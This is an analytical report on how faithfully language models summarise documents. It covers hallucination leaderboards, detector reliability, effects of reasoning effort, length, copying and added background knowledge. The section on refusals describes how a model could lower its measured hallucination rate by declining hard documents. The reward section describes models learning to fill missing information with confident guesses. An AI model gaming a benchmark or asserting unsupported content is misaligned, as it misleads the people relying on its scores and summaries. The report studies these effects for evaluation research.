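AlignScore was highest at the middle budget for all three kinds of document, while SummaC was highest at a different budget for each kind. On scientific papers, the largest budget gave the most faithful summaries according to SummaC and the least faithful according to AlignScore. These results show neither the steady decline that Yuan and Zhang report for GPT-5 nor a steady improvement.

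Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. If individual documents' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points (an illustrative figure, since the paper gives none), the 95% margin of error with 100 documents would be about 6 points for each average and about 8 for the difference between two averages. Using the same documents at each budget should narrow these margins somewhat. Even with all 800 documents, the margin for a difference would be about 3 points, so GPT-5's 0.7-point lead over the plain prompt could easily be chance.

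The fall from 97.6 to 74.7 on scientific papers is too large for the choice of documents to explain. The summaries themselves changed, and their word overlap with the human summaries also fell, from 22.8 to 19.5. But a lower detector score doesn't necessarily mean the summaries were less faithful, especially since the other detector's score rose. People would have to read the summaries to find out.

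### Newer tests of thinking effort

The closest evidence from 2026 is the comparison of hybrid models on conversations, where turning on thinking lowered claim precision by at most 0.4 points. This is consistent with Yuan and Zhang's finding that thinking brings no gain in faithfulness, but it suggests that any loss is small. Other experiments from 2026 vary the amount of thinking on tasks other than summarization, such as answering questions.

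*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on questions about a context supplied in the prompt, which makes it the nearest of these to summarisation. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, had models answer legal questions and cite a source for each claim. An automatic judge then looked up the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. The percentages below are hallucination rates, which Fan and colleagues define as the share of claims that failed this check:

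| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about a supplied context** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| **Legal answers with citations** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% | – |

When the models were given a context, more thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. Most of the increase in Claude's error rate came from questions about causes, where it rose from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the maximum setting. On questions about what Claude could directly perceive, the rate fell from 2.8% to 1.0% at the high setting, then rose to 2.5% at the maximum.

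GPT-5.2's legal answers improved greatly when it was allowed to think, but they were worse at medium effort than at low. They also became more detailed, with the number of different references rising from 647 without thinking to 920 at high effort. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer answers create more opportunities for error. Thinking did not help on medical guidelines, where GPT-5.2's rate was 72.7% without it and 74.0% with it.

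In the legal test, unlike in summarisation, the models had to recall suitable sources instead of working from a supplied document. Two other results in favour of thinking also come from tests of recall. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that the share of references that checked out rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort across 1,000 papers. *PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about things that do not exist, found that the small model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Thinking may help a model detect when its memory is unreliable, but a model writing a summary has the text and does not need to recall it.

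Tests of finding and copying information in a long prompt are more relevant, and their results are mixed. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that thinking made Qwen and Gemma models more accurate at retrieving a particular record and at counting items. *RecaLLM* (2026) found that models copied information less reliably after reasoning. Its models had to solve a maths problem, then use the answer to look up an entry in a dictionary included in the prompt. Once a model had solved the problem and begun the lookup, the researchers interrupted it and supplied the correct key and the exact words that came before the value. The model only had to copy the value, but it still did worse than when it looked up an entry without solving a problem first. Thinking could therefore help a model find a trial's main result in a long paper but make it more likely to copy the number wrongly.

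## What happens on long real-world documents?

On Vectara's newer test, which includes documents of up to 32,000 tokens, several of the most capable models of 2025 had far higher hallucination rates than a small, cheap one. By contrast, a 2024 study in which people checked summaries of whole novels found that the strongest model was much more faithful than the others. The study is better evidence on whether the claims were right, because the checkers had read the books, but its models are now old.

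### Vectara's newer leaderboard

Vectara replaced the articles behind its leaderboard in November 2025 because the leading models had bunched together at the top of the old one. The new set has 7,731 articles, up from 1,000, covering technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Many are short. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's guide to the project, gives a range of 50 to 24,000 words.

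The prompt requires the model to use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. The summary must keep the passage's tone and stay under 20% of its length. The ban on inference is stricter than most definitions of faithfulness. For example, the model would break the rules if it calculated George Harrison's age from two dates.

A commercial version of Vectara's HHEM detector then scores each summary, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model declines to summarise a document, Vectara leaves that document out of the model's hallucination rate and reports the answer rate separately, since a model could otherwise improve its ranking by refusing hard documents.

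Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 3.3%. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were not far behind. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B all exceeded 10%.

Chance can't explain the ten-point gap between the two Gemini models, because with this many articles the 95% margin of error is less than one point for either of them. Refusals can't explain it either. Vectara limited its chart of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time. Even if Flash-Lite had declined 5% of the documents and would have summarized all of those unfaithfully, its rate of unfaithful summaries would be only about 8.1%.

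It is harder to say which kind of capability, if any, causes the worse results. Gemini 3 Pro is larger than Flash-Lite, belongs to a newer generation and does more reasoning, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these differences. Newer models are not always worse, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did much better than the older R1. Mistral Large also did well, so a model doesn't have to be small to do well.

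The remaining possible explanation is reasoning, and Vectara describes the models with rates above 10% as "thinking models". But turning on thinking barely changed how faithfully the hybrid models summarized conversations. If reasoning models really are this much worse on Vectara's documents, their training may explain it more than the thinking itself does.

DEV.co suggests using the leaderboard to weigh the speed of small models against the accuracy of flagship ones, but at launch there was often no trade-off because the small model also scored better. Its advice to test a model on a sample of one's own documents before relying on the ranking is sounder.

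### How much depends on the detector?

All of these rates come from one detector, HHEM, which may exaggerate the gap between reasoning models and others. On Vectara's older articles, the gap between R1 and V3 shrank from about ten points to about one when language models judged the summaries instead of HHEM. The new leaderboard again shows reasoning models about ten points behind, but it has no second judge to check that result.

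Under the earlier formula for detector errors, Gemini 3 Pro's true rate of unfaithful summaries could depend heavily on how often HHEM wrongly flags its faithful ones. Suppose HHEM catches 80% of unfaithful summaries. If it also passes 97% of the faithful ones, Gemini 3 Pro's measured rate of 13.6% corresponds to a true rate of 13.8%. If it passes only 88% of Gemini 3 Pro's faithful summaries, the true rate is 2.4%. These inputs are illustrative, but a pass rate of 88% on faithful summaries would not be unusual for a detector on difficult text. Flash-Lite's low score suggests that HHEM rarely flags Flash-Lite's faithful summaries, but it is weak evidence of how often HHEM wrongly flags those of a model that writes differently.

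People would have to label some summaries by each model to settle the matter. Outsiders can't do this with Vectara's documents because the company keeps them private, with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. That leaves Vectara as the only party able to check the scores, and it has a commercial interest in them. It sells the detector and a product that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the leaderboard ends by recommending both, so it benefits when well-known models appear to hallucinate a lot. This doesn't make the results wrong, and it gives Vectara no obvious motive to favour Flash-Lite over Gemini 3 Pro.

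Results on Google's FACTS Grounding test, whose documents are also up to 32,000 tokens long, partly match Vectara's. Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor on both. But GPT-5 was among the best models on Google's test, so something other than document length must explain its poor result on Vectara's.

### Readers who knew the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used human annotators instead of the detector in *FABLES*, a study of summaries of novels. Human annotation is normally very expensive for novels because annotators have to read the whole book, so the researchers hired people who had already read the books. All 26 were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have learned the plots in training.

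The readers judged 3,158 claims from summaries by five models, or about 24 claims per summary. They found about 90% of Claude 3 Opus's claims faithful, compared with about 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 70% for the open model Mixtral. The stronger models of the day generally did better, and the differences were far larger than the half-point differences between models on conversations. But GPT-4 Turbo was no more faithful than the older GPT-4.

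The study can't show whether that pattern has lasted. None of the five models was a reasoning model in today's sense, and reasoning models do badly on Vectara's test. The systems also summarised each book in pieces and then merged the partial summaries, so merging may have caused some of the errors, as it did when GPT-4.1 lost a detail about vegetable sticks.

*FABLES* also gives a reason to distrust automatic scores on long documents. Kim and colleagues tried several language models as judges, and none agreed closely with the readers, especially on unfaithful claims. Most of these claims were about events or a character's state, and refuting them usually required indirect reasoning across the story. If a summary wrongly states that a character forgave her brother, the book may have no sentence that contradicts it, and a judge would have to infer the error from how she treats him over the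 next 200 pages.

### Length or difficulty?

Vectara found that hallucination rates generally rose with article length and were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones. The set contains 3,792 low-complexity articles and 3,939 high-complexity ones.

Vectara's examples show how different the two kinds are. The simple one is a news article in which a writer describes her panic attacks and asks experts how to stop them. The complex one comes from a computer chip's manual and explains how the state of 16 pins determines the way the chip starts up. Pins 0 to 4 set the order in which it tries different startup methods, pins 5 to 7 are reserved, and pins 8 and 9 matter only if it starts over a network.

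A summary of the manual can go wrong in ways that a summary of the panic article can't. It can contradict the source by swapping two groups of pins. It can also leave out the condition about the network, which turns a limited statement into a general one, the same fault Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of medical trials. The passage also repeatedly refers to tables elsewhere in the manual. A model that had learned the contents of those tables in training could fill them in, which would make the summary more useful to an engineer but less faithful to the passage.

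Vectara reported the effects of length and complexity separately, so part of either effect could be due to the other. Suppose that models hallucinate on 5% of simple articles and 15% of technical ones, whatever their length. If 20% of the short articles and 80% of the long ones are technical, the rate will be 7% for short articles and 13% for long ones. Length would appear to nearly double the rate even though it had no effect. Comparing simple and technical articles of the same length would separate the two effects, and 7,731 articles should be enough for that.

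Longer documents can also raise the share of summaries containing an error because they get longer summaries. The 20% rule allows ten words for a 50-word article and 4,800 for a 24,000-word one. If each claim had a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, about 5% of summaries with ten claims would contain an error, compared with about 18% of those with 40 claims. Scoring individual claims avoids this effect, which may be why the large test on conversations, which scored them that way, found models more faithful on long meetings than on short chats.

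The error rate per claim matters most to a reader who will act on one statement from a summary, and there is little evidence here that this rate is higher for long documents. A reader who needs the whole summary to be free of errors has more reason to worry if the summary is long.

### The middle of the document

Faithfulness also depends on where information appears in a long input. Earlier research had found that language models make less use of relevant information in the middle of a long prompt than of information near either end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found a similar pattern in summaries, which were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input than to those at the beginning or end.

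The researchers also changed the order of the documents, and the summaries became less faithful when the important ones were in the middle. This is a cleaner test than comparing long articles with short ones, because the text stays the same and so its length and difficulty can't explain the change.

As the input grew, the summaries at first became less faithful, but beyond a certain point they improved again because the models concentrated on the end. This improvement has a drawback, since a model can be accurate about the last few documents but cover little of the rest. The readers in *FABLES* noticed a similar problem in summaries that gave too much weight to events late in the book.

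Neglecting the middle of a long document makes a summary less complete, but not necessarily unfaithful. The summary becomes unfaithful when the model writes about the neglected part anyway. For example, it might describe the side effects in a long trial report based on a vague reading of that part or on information about similar drugs in its training data.

Automatic judges have the same weakness. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* found that the scores language models gave to summaries also changed with the order of the documents. A judge that gives too little attention to the middle could miss the passage that supports or refutes a claim, and so reject a correct claim or accept a wrong one. Telling the summarising model to focus on a particular part of the input shifted its focus, and more elaborate methods added little. That helps someone who already knows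 which part of a document matters, but people often ask for a summary to find that out.

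## Do length and wording explain the differences?

Capable models might look less faithful only because their summaries are longer and copy less from the source. But length explains almost none of the large gaps between models on Vectara's leaderboards, and refusals explain little more. Wording could matter a good deal, because in older systems, summaries that copied more were more faithful, but no published study seems to compare models from 2025 or 2026 at the same level of copying.

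### More claims, more chances of an error

Suppose that the source supports each claim in a summary with probability q, and that an error in one claim doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. The chance that a summary of n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is then:

1 − q^n

With q = 0.96, this is 18.5% for a summary of five claims and 45.8% for one of 15. Two models that are equally faithful on each claim can therefore have very different hallucination rates, and the one that includes more claims looks worse. But someone who reads three of the five-claim summaries has the same 45.8% chance of meeting an error as someone who reads one 15-claim summary.

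Errors in real summaries probably cluster, because a model that misreads a document may base several claims on the misreading. Suppose that 20% of documents are confusing and a model gets 20% of its claims about them wrong, but makes no mistakes about the rest. Overall, 4% of its claims are still unsupported, but length now matters much less:

| | 5 claims | 15 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 18.5% | 45.8% |
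| Errors only on confusing documents | 13.4% | 19.3% |

If a model has trouble understanding a document, a summary with five claims will usually contain an error already, so ten more claims add little to the hallucination rate.

Claim precision is 96% in all four cases, so the longer summaries don't score lower. But it doesn't show how many readers meet an error, which ranges from 13 to 46 in 100. Claim precision may also depend somewhat on length, because a longer summary usually adds finer details, such as doses and exceptions, and a model may get these wrong more often than the main finding.

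### Vectara's published lengths

For its older leaderboard, Vectara asked models for a concise summary but set no length limit, so length could differ between models. Its August 2025 table lists the average summary length for well over 100 models. The 25 models with hallucination rates below 2% averaged 76 words per summary, compared with 90 for the 28 models with rates of at least 10%.

The less faithful models wrote longer summaries, but the difference in length is far too small to account for their error rates. If the first group had averaged 90 words and made errors just as often per word, its average rate would have risen from 1.4% to about 1.6%, compared with 16% for the second group. The models with the shortest and longest summaries in the table also had similar rates. Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%, while a preview of QwQ-32B averaged 202 words and had a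 rate of 16.1%.

The same calculation works for individual models. If a model has a hallucination rate of h and its summaries average L words, its expected rate at 80 words is:

1 − (1 − h)^(80/L)

This assumes that errors are independent and that every model packs the same number of claims into each word. The last column of this table applies it:

| Model | Average words | Hallucination rate | Expected rate at 80 words |
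|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (original) | 88.2 | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 77.1 | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 78.9 | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 138.9 | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| o3 | 77.7 | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 83.6 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 96.4 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.9 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
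| Claude 4 Sonnet | 116.0 | 4.5% | 3.1% |

Length can't explain why the original R1 did so much worse than V3, because R1's summaries were shorter. At equal length, the gap would grow from 10.4 points to 11.3. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o wrote summaries of almost exactly the same length, yet o3's hallucination rate was more than four times as high.

The later DeepSeek models are the strongest evidence for the objection. R1's summaries were 76% longer than V3's, but the two models had about the same hallucination rate. If the longer summaries also contained more claims, R1 made fewer errors per claim. However, the large test on conversations, which used the same two versions and counted claims directly, found R1 half a point less faithful. R1 may have used more words for each claim, or the two detectors may give different results.

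GPT-5's extra words did not raise its hallucination rate on Vectara's test. Its summaries were longer at the high thinking setting than at the minimal one, but its hallucination rate was less than a third as high. Yuan and Zhang found the reverse when they raised GPT-5's thinking setting, although they used other detectors and other kinds of document.

Vectara's newer leaderboard gives the objection no more support. In a March 2026 copy, one model averaged 172 words with a hallucination rate of 1.8%, and another averaged 96 words with a rate of 3.3%. The second model's expected rate at 172 words would be 5.8%, so adjusting for length widens the gap from 1.5 points to 4. Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to have been about 4.4 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's for length to explain why it did so much worse at launch. Apart from Flan-T5-large, no two models on the older leaderboard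 differed that much in length, though the newer one's longer articles allow more variation.

A better test would vary only the length of one model's summaries. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), whose tests included Arabic summaries, reports that simple constraints such as length limits reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%. Even a 30% reduction would leave o3's unfaithfulness rate on Vectara's test well above GPT-4o's.

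Adjusting for length can also hide a real fault. Yuan and Zhang warn that reasoning may lead to "over-elaboration" when a summary should compress its source. If reasoning makes a model add doubtful details, those details make the summary both longer and less faithful. Adjusting for length would then discount some of these errors, even though readers would still see them.

### Refusing difficult documents

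A model can lower its hallucination rate without getting better at summarising, by declining the documents it would have summarised badly. Suppose a test has 900 easy documents and 100 hard ones, and a model writes unfaithful summaries of 2% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If it summarises everything, 48 of its 1,000 summaries are unfaithful, a rate of 4.8%. If it declines 80 of the hard documents, only 24 of its 920 summaries are unfaithful, a rate of 2.6%.

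Vectara's prompt for the newer leaderboard tells models to reply that they are unable to summarise a text if its content is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient. A cautious model might therefore decline a confusing passage that another model would attempt. Vectara's published answer rate doesn't show which documents a model declined.

Vectara attributes refusals on the older leaderboard to content filters that reacted to particular words, so the declined documents were not necessarily harder. It also says that the rates cover only the 831 documents, out of 1,000, that every model summarised. That would prevent any model from improving its rate by refusing documents, but the description seems to be out of date. GPT-4o's published rate of 1.5% is impossible with 831 summaries, because 12 unfaithful ones would give 1.4% and 13 would give 1.6%.

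If the rates instead cover only the documents each model summarized, refusals could change the order of models with similar scores. Kimi-K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%, while GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and answered everything. Kimi-K2 would lose its lead if it had summarized the documents it declined and 5% of those summaries were unfaithful.

Refusals can't explain the larger gaps. R1, V3, o3 and GPT-4o all had answer rates of 100% on the older leaderboard. On the newer one, refusals could account for less than half of Flash-Lite's lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

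### Copying and faithfulness

The easiest way to write a faithful summary is to copy sentences from the source. A copied sentence can still mislead out of context, but the model has no chance to change a number or add a fact. A more abstractive summary, which rewords the source, creates more chances for these errors. If one model's summaries are more faithful than another's, that model may understand the source better, or it may just copy more.

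Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, developed a way to distinguish faithfulness gained by copying from other gains in faithfulness. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that appear in the source. They sorted news headlines into four equal groups by coverage and trained a copy of BART, a small language model, on each group. Nothing in the training was meant to improve faithfulness, so these four models show how much faithfulness a system can gain by copying alone.

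For each model, three people judged whether the source supported each of 200 headlines. The faithfulness score is the percentage of judgements that were favourable:

| Training headlines | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 |

Joining these four points gives a curve. A system's "effective faithfulness" is the difference between its score and the curve's value at the same coverage. A system above the curve is more faithful than its copying alone would explain.

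Ladhak and colleagues tested several systems this way, including a model trained on all the headlines and a method called Loss Truncation, which discards the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. They also built a selector, which takes one headline from each of the four models and uses a detector to choose the least copied one that still seems faithful. The curve values here come from straight lines between the four points:

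| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all headlines | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation has the highest faithfulness score, but a model trained simply to copy would do about as well at the same coverage. Only the selector lies above the curve. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that methods like Loss Truncation gain mostly by copying more, but their figures for headlines don't fully support this. Along the curve, the extra copying would add only about 0.6 points, whereas Loss Truncation gained 3.8 over ordinary training. With 200 headlines per system, however, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

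The trade-off is a tendency that a good system can partly escape. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to pick the least copied faithful headline from the four models, faithfulness reached 98% with a coverage of only 63.6. One of their how-to examples shows why new wording need not be an error. An article advises people with bowel disease to drink eight glasses of water a day, and possibly to have drinks such as Gatorade after a severe attack. Two systems wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated". The selector's version replaced "water" with "fluids", a word that covers the article's advice better.

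More recent work confirms that copying helps, at least within a single model. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to use pairs of words from the source. With a Llama model, the method made summaries more faithful according to both human judges and automatic measures, and the judges found them just as readable. But the wording was less original. Of the words in human-written news summaries that weren't in the article, Llama used 4% without the method and 2% with it.

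### Does wording explain the gap between R1 and V3?

Differences in copying could produce a gap as large as the ten points between the original R1 and V3. Among the four headline models, faithfulness fell by 15 points as coverage fell from 74 to 50. But those models are far weaker than R1, and a better model may be able to reword a text with much less risk of being unfaithful to it.

Results from different detectors also suggest that wording contributes to the differences. R1's gap with V3 nearly closed when language models replaced HHEM as the judge, possibly because R1 reworded more freely and HHEM mistook some of the rewording for unsupported claims. But the gap could also have closed because the language models missed real errors that HHEM caught.

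But capable models don't always copy less. GPT-5, the most faithful system in Yuan and Zhang's comparison, also reworded its sources the least, so adjusting for copying would probably reduce its lead.

Researchers could extend the method of Ladhak and colleagues to current models without training new ones. They could prompt each model to stay closer to the source's wording or move further from it, have people check the summaries, and plot each model's faithfulness against how much it copies. If R1's curve lay below V3's, R1 would be less faithful even when both copied the same amount.

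As a simpler first step, anyone could calculate the coverage of R1's and V3's summaries and check whether R1 copies less, because Vectara has published the source documents and the models' summaries from its older leaderboard. If R1 doesn't copy less, copying can't explain the gap. If it does, people would still have to read the summaries that HHEM flagged to find out how many contain real errors.

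## Why might a capable model add to its source?

A more capable model may misread a document less often and still write less faithful summaries, because it has more background knowledge that it could add. Additions seem to explain most of the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and V3. When people checked a sample of both models' summaries, they found that R1 made far more additions than V3 that were true but not in the article, and about as many serious errors. It is less clear why R1 adds more, because most evidence on possible causes comes from question answering rather than summarisation.

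### Misreadings and additions

A model can produce an unsupported claim by misunderstanding the document or by adding something from outside it:

unsupported claims = misreadings + additions

Greater capability should reduce misreadings. If it also increases additions, the total could move either way, as these invented figures for 1,000 claims show:

| | Misreadings | Additions | Unsupported claims |
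|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Stronger model that adds little | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Stronger model that adds a lot | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The choice of detector can then determine which model looks better. Suppose a detector catches every misreading but only a third of additions. It would find about 33 unsupported claims by the weaker model and 25 by the stronger model that adds a lot, even though the stronger model actually made more.

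Overgeneralised claims are closer to additions, because a model can understand a trial perfectly and still claim too much for it.

### What R1 added

For Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, five people checked 50 pairs of summaries by R1 and V3. The company chose the pairs at random from those in which its detector, HHEM, had flagged one model's summary of an article and passed the other's. The annotators classed unsupported text as benign if it agreed with common knowledge or sound reasoning, as in FaithBench:

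| | Summaries with unsupported text | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 | 7 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more unfaithful summaries than V3, and 26 of the 27 were benign. For example, one passage named a show called *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts, and R1 added that the show was South Korean. R1 also called the 2011 film *Rio* "animated", which is true but wasn't in the passage. A model may supply missing context when it summarizes short fragments like these, so R1 might add less to a complete article.

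The results also suggest that HHEM was mostly right about R1. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. Those percentages and the counts in the table imply that HHEM flagged between 40 and 46 of R1's summaries, with at most three false alarms. HHEM was therefore not simply mistaking free rewording for unsupported text.

However, the same percentages imply that HHEM missed unsupported text in about three in ten of the V3 summaries it passed. The ten-point gap on Vectara's leaderboard probably overstates the difference between the models. But R1 usually had trouble with these articles, and V3 may do better on others.

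Language models used as judges missed most of R1's additions. With a simple prompt, the judge agreed with the annotators on 14% of R1's summaries and 63% of V3's. A judge that passed every summary would have agreed on 8% and 62%. These misses help explain why the gap between R1 and V3 nearly closed when language models replaced HHEM. Telling the judge to check each sentence separately raised its agreement on R1's summaries to 78%.

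The sample can't be used to estimate how often R1 adds true details in general. HHEM's verdicts determined which pairs were eligible, so the sample overrepresents the errors HHEM detects best. Vectara acknowledges that this may have inflated R1's share of benign additions.

### Four possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a capable model might add to its source. Only one of them has had a direct test on summaries among the studies discussed here:

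| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from training competes with the document | Models that know more add more | Mostly from answering questions |
| Training rewards correct answers, wherever they come from | Additions increase after this training | Inferred from maths and factual questions |
| The model's thinking acts as a second source | Errors in the thinking reappear in the summary | A direct test on summaries |
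| Training on people's preferences favours confident, general statements | Summaries become more sweeping after this training | Indirect, from summaries of science |

#### Knowledge from training

A model's parameters store a lot of information from its training data. When the model writes about a document, both that information and the document can influence what it writes.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a passage contradicts what a model learned in training. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer throughout the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

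The researchers measured this with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + replacement answers)

For example, if a model gives the original answer for 20 altered passages, the replacement for 50 and something else for 30, its ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. When the researchers trained versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose with model size on every set of questions.

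Training could largely correct the problem. When Longpre and colleagues included altered passages in the training data, the models almost stopped relying on memorised answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also found little memorisation in systems that retrieved good evidence, and even less as they retrieved more passages.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 newer models a similar test, using passages written by a language model to support false answers to about 1,000 school science questions. One passage supported the answer that a branch floats on water because wood is magnetic. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. When given a passage and told to use nothing else, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. On a subset of the questions, people gave the passage's answer 95% of the time.

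Another part of the test is closer to summarisation. Ming and colleagues removed the answer from a passage and told the model to reply "unknown" if the passage didn't contain it. Larger models did this better than smaller ones from the same family, even though larger models usually have more knowledge they could use to supply an answer. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 10.3 points higher than the small version.

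GPT-4o's poor result on the false passages may also have more to do with their unusual claims, such as that wood is magnetic, than with how the model treats documents in general. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared several collections of misleading evidence and found that models accepted FaithEval's the least. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models, including GPT-4o, followed a misleading document 95% to 99% of the time when instructed to answer only from it.

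Other studies give more reason for concern. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on tasks that depended on a supplied text when the text conflicted with its knowledge, the largest drop of any model tested. *MillStone* (2025) cites ConflictBank research in which larger models were more susceptible to such conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) argues that knowledge from training has more influence as the input gets longer, which could matter for summaries of long reports.

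Even so, conflict is the wrong test for many additions. A model that adds the pineal gland to the melatonin report doesn't have to reject anything in the report. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, measured additions more directly. They gave models sentences from Wikipedia, asked "With this information, tell me about [Topic]", and calculated how much of each answer the sentences supported. These are the results for 20 topics when all the sentences were true:

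| Model | Share of the answer that the text supported |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 76.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 55.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 49.6% |

About half of o3's answers came from outside the text. The prompt didn't forbid outside knowledge, and a user might have welcomed some of it. But the results don't suggest that models add more simply because they know more. The larger Llama model stayed slightly closer to the text than the smaller one, and the reasoning models added more than all the others.

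*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how common associations can override a prompt. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because their training data usually associates short distances with walking. But the main result assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two answers. A source document normally does change it, so the account may not extend to summaries.

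Results from question answering may also exaggerate the risk for summaries. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gave models contradictory sources and found that the models were more faithful when they summarised the sources than when they reasoned from them.

#### Rewards for correct answers

Developers train many reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward them for correct final answers. If nothing penalises unsupported steps, a model can learn to fill gaps instead of pointing them out.

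Consider a question whose answer is missing from the supplied passage. The model can recall the right answer with probability p. It earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an admission that the passage doesn't contain the answer:

- Expected reward for filling the gap: p
- Reward for admitting the gap: 0

Filling the gap raises the expected reward whenever the model has any chance of being right. If the developer deducts c for using unsupported information, a model with probability p of being right gets p − c on average for filling the gap, so the penalty discourages this only if c is greater than p. A penalty of 0.8 would stop a model that is right 70% of the time, but not one that is right 90% of the time. Under this reward, a more knowledgeable model needs a larger penalty to keep it within the text.

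In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied a similar reward in practice by training four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. All the ordinary training problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward. After training, the models almost never gave it, even when a problem could not be solved. One such problem omitted the first number of a sequence. A trained model assumed that the sequence had 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

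The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining them. A model that always answers and is right with probability p earns 0.9p on this mixture. One that also recognises the unanswerable problems earns 0.9p + 0.1, so it now pays to notice that information is missing. The change had a large effect on three of the four models. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for the mixture:

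| Model | Unanswerable maths problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% |

The improvement on factual questions is hard to interpret because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical. A model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

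Summarising is also very different from solving these problems. A maths problem with missing information forces the model to either guess or decline, whereas a model writing a summary can leave the missing detail out. It doesn't need to mention the pineal gland to summarise the melatonin trial, for example. The reward explanation works for summaries only if the habit of filling gaps carries over to a task that doesn't require it.

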